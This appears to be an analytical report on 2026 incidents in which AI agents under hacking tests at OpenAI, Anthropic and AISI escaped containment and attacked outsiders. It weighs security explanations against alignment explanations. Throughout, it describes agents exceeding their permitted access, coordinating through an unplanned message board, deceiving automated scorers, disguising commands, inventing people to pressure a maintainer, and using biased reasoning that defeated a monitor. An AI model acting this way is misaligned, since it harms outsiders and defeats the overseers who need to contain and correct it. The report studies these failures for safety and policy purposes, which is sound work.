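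Scores can also create obligations. FIRST points out that businesses processing card payments must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A business covered by this rule would have to act if the deleted database scored 6.6, but could ignore the problem if it scored zero.

Even arguments about the score can be useful. The reporter, the software's team and the Eclipse Foundation's security staff often score a flaw separately and then agree on one score. With a misaligned agent, they would have to discuss whether the attacker was the agent, its user or nobody.

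The main danger is that companies would deal only with failures they can reproduce and patch. Wixey cites research in which the median organisation could fix only 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Staff with that backlog have to postpone most repairs, and they could easily postpone work on a misaligned disposition that has a low score and no patch. It would then be recorded as a vulnerability without anyone working on its cause.

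The records would also overrepresent failures that are easy to confirm. Developers could easily confirm frequent and dramatic failures, such as deleting a database. They would often be unable to reproduce rare failures, and might have the same problem with failures that a model avoids when it recognises a test. If officials used the number of confirmed reports to judge how common misalignment was, they would underestimate it. A warning that the figures were incomplete might not help much. As Wixey says, people still use CVSS scores to measure risk, although FIRST tells them not to.

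Adding a few fields to the form would reduce the problem. They could record how many trials the tester ran and how many failed, whether anyone had asked for the behaviour, and what happened in the same trials after retraining. The form could also distinguish "contained" from "corrected", so that a company could not close a case just by cutting off the agent's access.

To compare failure rates from different companies, testers would also need to use the same tasks and conditions. The Frontier Model Forum has called for standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive work "even when no adversarial inputs are present".

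## How the AI agent attacks of 2026 were first labelled and later explained

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked people or organisations outside the test. Each had to decide whether it was dealing with a security failure, a misaligned model or both, and published its view at the time. Comparing their early and later accounts is the most direct way to check whether a security label stops people from looking for causes in the model.

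Staff had asked the models to break into computers to test their hacking skill, but only into targets set up for the test. They had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so that the tests would measure everything the models could do. Without being told to, the models attacked outsiders while looking for another way to complete the task.

### OpenAI's warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face

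In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in training was given a task that required files it could not download. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but like other agents it could fetch software from a shared internal server. It attacked that server to try to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

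By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A security alarm went off the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

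The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' passwords. It then blocked the routes the agents had used, reported the flaw to the server software's maker, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got onto the internet through a different flaw and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

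The repairs were sensible, but OpenAI restarted the tests with models that still tended to attack the server when they couldn't solve a task. Some of these models had been trained while the first message board was open. They found another way out within about a day. This is very close to the danger that the third claim about crowding out describes.

It is harder to show that the security label caused the mistake. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time, so poor communication may be enough to explain it. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone proposed studying the models and was refused because the matter belonged to security. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

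The public also first heard about the attack as a security problem. On 16 July Hugging Face published a "security incident disclosure", which the programmer Simon Willison lists among the early documents in his account. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions, but could not tell which model they ran on. As far as Hugging Face could tell, criminals might have been using a model as a tool.

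OpenAI knew more when it came forward on 21 July, but used similar language. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" and chief executive Sam Altman's reference to a "significant security incident". Outsiders described the attack differently. The news site Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, who wrote, "The AI itself was the attacker", and reported that experts considered the attack a classic example of misalignment.

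### What OpenAI and outside researchers concluded in August

OpenAI's August report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, and describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned. It attributes that behaviour partly to the test, ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

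Training was also to blame, which nobody could have learned by examining the server. OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and found that the models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and the rate at which they improperly shared information rose sharply.

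OpenAI plans to isolate its research systems better, monitor chains of thought more widely, do more alignment training, and reorganise its incident response. The alignment training includes teaching models early on about the harm that unauthorised access can do, and discouraging it later in training. OpenAI will also set thresholds of misbehaviour at which it must intervene in a training run.

OpenAI had asked why the models attacked and planned to change how it trains them, but it had not yet shown that the changes would work. It found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This finding compares two settings for a model and does not measure the effect of retraining. OpenAI stopped using the model that led the attack on 25 July, and its report describes no retrained version.

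OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

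Wijk and colleagues give a different motive from OpenAI, which says that agents went to Hugging Face to steal solutions. They found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained properly. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

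The difference affects the remedy, because training a model not to copy answers may not stop it from deceiving whoever checks its work. OpenAI's plan covers both, and its report also mentions attempts to fool the scorer. Agents that try to deceive a checker are also a problem for investigators, who depend on the same records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised one command as another, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw reached the logs that its graders and monitors use.

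The three researchers focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation or its planned safeguards. Their report therefore can't explain why OpenAI let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July, which readers would need to know to judge whether the security label did any harm.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its withdrawal

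OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers, in an exercise built by an outside firm. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

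- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one, and took user data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a real company's systems after its intended target had shut down, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

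Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It reasoned that the instructions had misled the models, which then, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for simulated ones. But in its July report, Anthropic also said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed, and it promised more training in this area.

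A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues. The company wrote that containment and monitoring were critical but "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". By 10 September, Anthropic had published a full alignment assessment that withdrew the July interpretation. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had said.

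The assessment identifies two forms of misalignment. The first is biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The second is recklessness, in which they kept trying to finish a narrow task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic had to correct its search for incidents as well as its explanation of them. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found some that the first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

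The January incident fits the July label better than the other three do. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept it running. It then broke into an outsider's computer without considering whether it had permission.

### How Anthropic tested its models' account of themselves

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the result of each of its commands, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only three cases, or 1% of its actions.

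The researchers also edited what the model saw at points in the original transcript and re-ran it from there. When they added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told bluntly that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

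Better information mostly did not change Mythos 5's behaviour, though it should have if the model had only misjudged where it was. This is the strongest reason to reject the July explanation.

The July explanation fails in a different way for Opus 4.7, which wrote openly that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but the model continued less often when a notice forbade access, in 23% of runs instead of about 69%. Anthropic had treated the internal research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but when researchers re-ran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

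To see how newer models would behave, Anthropic tested each model in 150 runs of simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true this time.

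Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out exercises that taught the model when to stop, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It had trained one version with these exercises and one without. It suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and it released the version without them, which employees found more usable.

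In a later experiment, researchers took a half-trained Mythos 5 and finished its training with more exercises of this kind. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The new version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This result gives Anthropic something to change in its training, which an explanation based on a faulty internet setting would not have done. But most of the improvement in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 can't be credited to the investigation, since Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it.

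The assessment also found that biased reasoning can defeat a security measure. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's chain of thought referred to a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

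Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied heavily on AI graders to sort the results. Its attempts to read the models' internal states were inconclusive. Anthropic stressed that the models had pursued only the tasks they were given, and had not coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

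The first explanation has stayed in circulation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. On 1 September, a day after Anthropic had named the two alignment issues, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) still attributed the access to "misconfigured test environments". An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view, but anyone counting causes from such records would misclassify these incidents.

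### AISI's incident and its alignment investigation

AISI found its incident through ordinary security monitoring on 28 July, when unusual data leaving a test system triggered an alarm. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and declared a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

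In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the models internet access on purpose.

On 4 August, AISI drew three lessons from the incident, about internet access, live monitoring and the design of tests. All three concern the model's surroundings, as one would expect from a security report. But AISI said in the same report that it was also analysing the incident "from both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective". By then it had scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

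AISI published its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) on 23 October. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task in a simulation without internet access. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

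With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as execution. The researchers then added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban therefore usually stopped the attack, although the model's own judgement that it would harm a real person had not been enough.

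Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should make mistakes in both directions. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the biased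 reasoning that Anthropic found. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target, and read the chains of thought to see why models sometimes held back.

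| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
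| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their dispositions may be quite different. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if it had better tools or an easier victim. Counting only successful breaches would miss this difference.

The low rates for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's results may mislead in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only hacking challenges, relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, and had no detailed information about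 how the companies trained the models.

Such rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about 30% of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or less of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and used exercises with no permitted solution. Both teams found that Mythos 5 was much worse than its successors, but neither can say how often any of these models would attack someone in ordinary use.

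### Whether the security label delayed the search for causes

The published explanations came about five weeks to almost three months after the first labels. For OpenAI, the end date is 26 August, when it issued a public misalignment notice about the attack, according to Järviniemi and colleagues' references.

| Organisation | First label | Explanation that included the model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
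| OpenAI | Security incident, 5 July internally and 21 July in public | Misalignment notice, 26 August | 52 days from the internal label, 36 from the public one |
| Anthropic | Mainly an operational failure, 30 July | Two alignment issues, 31 August; full assessment by 10 September | 32 days, then up to 42 |
| AISI | Security incident, 28 July | Alignment investigation, 23 October | 87 days |

Any delay that the label caused was probably shorter than these gaps, because it took hundreds of simulated runs to learn why a model had attacked somebody. AISI had the longest gap, but it announced within a week of the alarm that it was looking at alignment.

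In July, Anthropic explained the incidents partly by what its models believed, which is a question about the models. It got the answer wrong because it trusted the models' own account and, as it later said, wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The mistake had little to do with looking for attackers, and a company with no interest in security could have made it too.

Security reporting also started most of these investigations. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted OpenAI to contact it, and both companies' inquiries had turned up the same stolen passwords, so they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's earliest known incidents, from January and April, had gone unnoticed for months, and its alignment tests before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. Without the alarms and disclosures,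 alignment researchers might not have known which transcripts to study.

The strongest evidence that the label did harm is still how OpenAI handled the weeks before the attack. Its responders knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages through a server meant for software, and from 5 July they had a formal incident to investigate. The agents often wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer, so someone who had read a sample before the tests restarted on 7 July might well have seen that repairing the server would not be enough. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after the restart.

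OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a misalignment protocol to its incident response plan. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who can stop a test. Either an attempt to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents will trigger it. The activity that caused the alarm of 27 June included both.

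## Whether better security would have been enough

OpenAI repaired its server on 5 and 6 July 2026 and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again. Proper isolation would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever they were inclined to do. The weak defences would also have done little harm if the agents had not been inclined to attack outsiders. People disagree about which of these points should guide what companies do next. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes two communities in conflict over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Each tends to think that the other's explanation draws attention away from the real cause.

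### The case that companies skipped basic precautions

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes security executives who blame the people who built the tests. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, says that if nothing but the model itself keeps it away from real systems, the weak point is the environment and "not the model". Aviv Nahum of Above Security saw "preventable security mistakes" and no "autonomous rebellion". In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) cites experts who similarly think that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control such agents.

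The best argument that better security would have been enough is that a barrier works regardless of why the agent misbehaved. A company can also fix a network setting in a day, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took weeks or months to explain their models' behaviour. Anthropic's four incidents support this argument. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in exercises from the same outside firm, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Correct settings at that firm would probably have prevented all four by keeping the models' reckless behaviour inside a simulation.

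Practitioners also say that agents have behaved like this for years. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3.ai, recalls a prototype that a colleague ran at home in 2019. The agent logged in to a device with a default password it had looked up online, and a misconfigured firewall then let it scan systems outside the colleague's network. Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a hacking exercise because the answer might be on the system behind it. Both recommend treating agents like insider threats by limiting their permissions and recording everything they do.

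But these stories are also evidence about what agents are inclined to do. Peña says of such an agent that "it's going to want to win at all costs". Armadin responded partly by giving its agents rules and context, and by keeping them from constantly looking for the hidden data that counts as success in an exercise. Those changes affect what an agent tries to do as well as what it can reach. And if agents have been leaving their test environments since 2019, the cause is unlikely to be carelessness at one or two laboratories.

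Basic precautions would not have stopped everything either. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about and so could not have patched. A company can still set up several barriers and shut its agents down quickly if one barrier fails, and the practitioners could fairly reply that OpenAI did neither in time.

### The case that containment hides a worsening problem

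People who see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment worry that a better barrier would stop an agent from getting out without changing its disposition to try. The company would see fewer incidents, conclude that the model is safe and give it more access, perhaps in places with weaker barriers. If models are also getting better at concealing their reasoning, the company may not discover the problem until it causes serious damage.

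In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Some security specialists share part of this worry. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to tighten security after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

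How much a company can achieve by improving its operations depends on how deep the problem goes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz applies this to Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If AI safety mainly requires "operational excellence" and people who care about the outcome, he argues, Anthropic has some operations to fix but can probably succeed. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone".

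One answer is that containment can reveal misalignment, because a barrier that records each blocked attempt gives researchers evidence about the model's disposition without harming anybody. OpenAI had evidence of this kind in June, when its staff saw agents exchanging messages through a server meant for software. The problem stays hidden only if staff count a blocked attempt as a security success and don't investigate further.

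It is also unclear whether models' dispositions are generally getting worse. In AISI's simulated challenges, the newest Claude models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its two predecessors. The newer Claude models may have been gaming the test, as Cotra warned models could, especially since they often suspected they were being tested.

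In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) accept both explanations. They call the companies' testing procedures "dangerously inadequate", but trace the danger to the alignment problem, which they consider unsolved. They want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test models, because these attacks happened before the models were publicly available. Rules that apply only at a product's release would have come too late.

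### A security problem without a ready solution

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology", which society can manage much as it has managed earlier ones. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree with the security practitioners that the incidents are "primarily a security story", and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they deny that companies can secure agents just by applying thirty-year-old security methods. They expect today's defences to fail as agents become more capable, unless somebody invests in better ones.

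They want this investment to go into research on controlling agents, tools that make existing research usable, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They think extra money is more likely to reduce the risk if it is spent on control rather than alignment, because companies had neglected control techniques that already existed. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and think society should identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

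Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This admission makes their account more credible, but the account still has a weakness. Their optimism about control depends on companies adopting it, and they have already misjudged whether companies would take basic precautions.

Their preference for control over alignment may also be temporary. A neglected field offers many easy improvements, but they run out once companies have made them. Control and alignment also overlap. Mythos 5's biased reasoning made one of Anthropic's monitors much less effective, so reducing that bias would have strengthened security too.

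People have to list particular dangers before they can build defences against them. That works well for biological weapons, which governments have worried about for decades, but less well for a general tendency to keep pursuing a task regardless of the harm, since that tendency could cause damage wherever people use agents.

### The case that talk of misalignment protects companies

The crowding-out complaint is usually that attention to security displaces concern about misalignment. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make the reverse complaint, that talk of misaligned agents hides managers' decisions. In a report published by Princeton University, they analyse the attack on Hugging Face as a case of "AI model hazards", their term for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which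 the law can hold a company responsible.

Their main evidence is a 64-day timeline drawn from OpenAI's disclosures. It starts on 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access, and ends on 29 July, when OpenAI found one last copy of the model still running. In between, staff let the tests continue after an alarm and restarted them after a partial repair. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but did not shut the research models down until 23 July. An investigator can ask why each event happened without any theory about the agents' goals.

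The choice of words could have legal consequences, since a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it", because OpenAI can then present the attack as new and unforeseeable. Klonick (2026) had argued in July, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

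Wider research on AI incidents gives them some support. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect failures of human oversight and harms from how people use AI systems. It found many cases of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, and only a weak link between a model's capabilities and the risk of harm. Those cases are a poor guide to agents that can get into another company's servers on their own, but they show that the people around a system often contribute to the harm.

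However, managers also decide how to train a model. Anthropic, for example, chose to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises on when to stop. That choice bears directly on corporate responsibility, and Anthropic recognised its importance by studying why the model behaved as it did. An investigator who looked only at network settings and on-call decisions would have missed that choice. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that a model's outputs result from human processes and decisions, which is a good reason to include training in the investigation.

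They also write that there is no evidence that these agents were impossible to control. This is a strong point against OpenAI, but we can infer little from it about more capable agents.

#### Whether misalignment would excuse a company

Whether a company can use misalignment as a defence depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a claimant generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A company that had never seen an agent attack a server could try to call the first attack unforeseeable. That would be harder if it had already published a study finding that its models tend to attack servers, so research on models' dispositions could help claimants. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may in any case treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

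Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. American courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, proposes treating advanced AI the same way. The company would then pay whether the harm came from a model's bad disposition or a bad network setting, so it would matter much less whether the failure was labeled misalignment or a security problem. The company would also have a financial reason to reduce whichever risk was cheaper to reduce.

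Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for strict liability but notes that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI development, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Strict liability also does nothing about harm that nobody detects or can trace to a particular model.

### When security and alignment can replace each other

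The four positions differ partly on numbers. Suppose that in each task an agent makes an attempt with probability p, containment fails with probability q, and an outsider is harmed only if both happen. If the two are independent, so that containment is no weaker in the tasks where the agent makes an attempt, the chance of harm in each task is p × q.

Take an older model that makes an attempt in 80% of tasks and a newer one that does so in 30%. These are roughly the rates at which Mythos 5 and its successors did severe harm in Anthropic's simulated exercises, which tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they are much too high for ordinary use. Assume also that containment fails 5% of the time:

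Older model: 80% × 5% = 4%

Newer model: 30% × 5% = 1.5%

Over 1,000 tasks, the newer model would cause about 15 harmful incidents instead of 40. But the company could get the same result with the older model by improving containment until it failed only 1.875% of the time, since 80% × 1.875% is also 1.5%. To this extent security and alignment can replace each other, and a company could sensibly choose the cheaper one. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for control amounts to a bet that containment is currently easier to improve than alignment.

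The choice changes if q rises. A more capable agent can find weaknesses that an earlier one would have missed, so the same defences fail more often. The table shows the chance of harm per task if q rises to 20% (an invented figure) or 100%. The last column adds a hypothetical model that makes an attempt in only 3% of tasks.

| Chance that containment fails (q) | p = 80% | p = 30% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
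| 5% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 16% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 80% | 30% | 3% |

With q at 20%, the newer model causes harm in 6% of tasks, more than the older model did when q was 5%. A company can therefore improve its model's disposition and still see more incidents if the model's skill at getting past defences grows faster. To return to 1.5% by retraining alone, the company would have to reduce p to 7.5%.

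In the bottom row, q is 100% because the company has given the agent access on purpose. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers can't do its job if a barrier stops it from moving money. The chance of harm is then p. Security can still limit the damage, for example through a spending limit that makes each bad payment smaller or backups that can restore a deleted database, but no barrier stops a bad decision before it takes effect.

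This also suggests how security could crowd out alignment without anyone intending it. Replacing the older model with the newer one prevents 500 incidents per 1,000 tasks when q is 100%, but only 25 when q is 5%, so retraining appears to achieve little inside a well-contained laboratory. If managers set the alignment budget by the number of incidents there, they will spend too little on aligning a model that customers later connect to their bank accounts.

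#### Why attempts and failures are not independent

An agent is likely to attempt harm in the same situations where containment is most likely to fail. The great majority of tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board were ones no model had solved. An agent that can't solve a task has a reason to look for another way to complete it, and plenty of time to do so.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with p at 10% and q at 1%, and the other half are very hard, with p at 50% and q at 9%. The average p is 30% and the average q is 5%, which multiply to a 1.5% chance of harm. The true chance is 2.3%, the average of 0.1% for the easy tasks and 4.5% for the hard ones. A company that measured p and q separately and multiplied the averages would underestimate the harm by about a third.

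Communication between agents can cause a much larger error. If 100 agents each have p at 30% and q at 5%, the formula predicts one or two harmful incidents, with a 78% chance that at least one agent causes harm. If that agent then shares its route with the others, q could rise to nearly 100% for all of them, and around 30 of the 100 might cause harm. This is one reason the message board mattered more than the individual flaws OpenAI repaired.

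A model's disposition can also affect q directly, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. In such cases, improving alignment reduces both p and q, so spending only on security misses part of the benefit.

### Why METR thought Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic uses a longer version of this calculation to judge whether its models' misalignment could cause a catastrophe, a much more serious outcome than the summer's attacks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about what its models can do in secret, how likely they are to have bad dispositions, and how likely its precautions are to prevent harm. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations. If they did, it thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

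According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary for security readers, the company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate OpenAI's agents, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

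So neither alignment nor security accounted for much of the models' safety. The models might have had bad dispositions, and the monitoring might have missed them, but they were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Companies are spending billions to make models more capable, which removes that protection. If a model's chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan rose from 1% to 50%, the risk would be fifty times larger even if its disposition and the company's safeguards stayed the same.

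The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about later models.

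### What security practice adds whatever the cause

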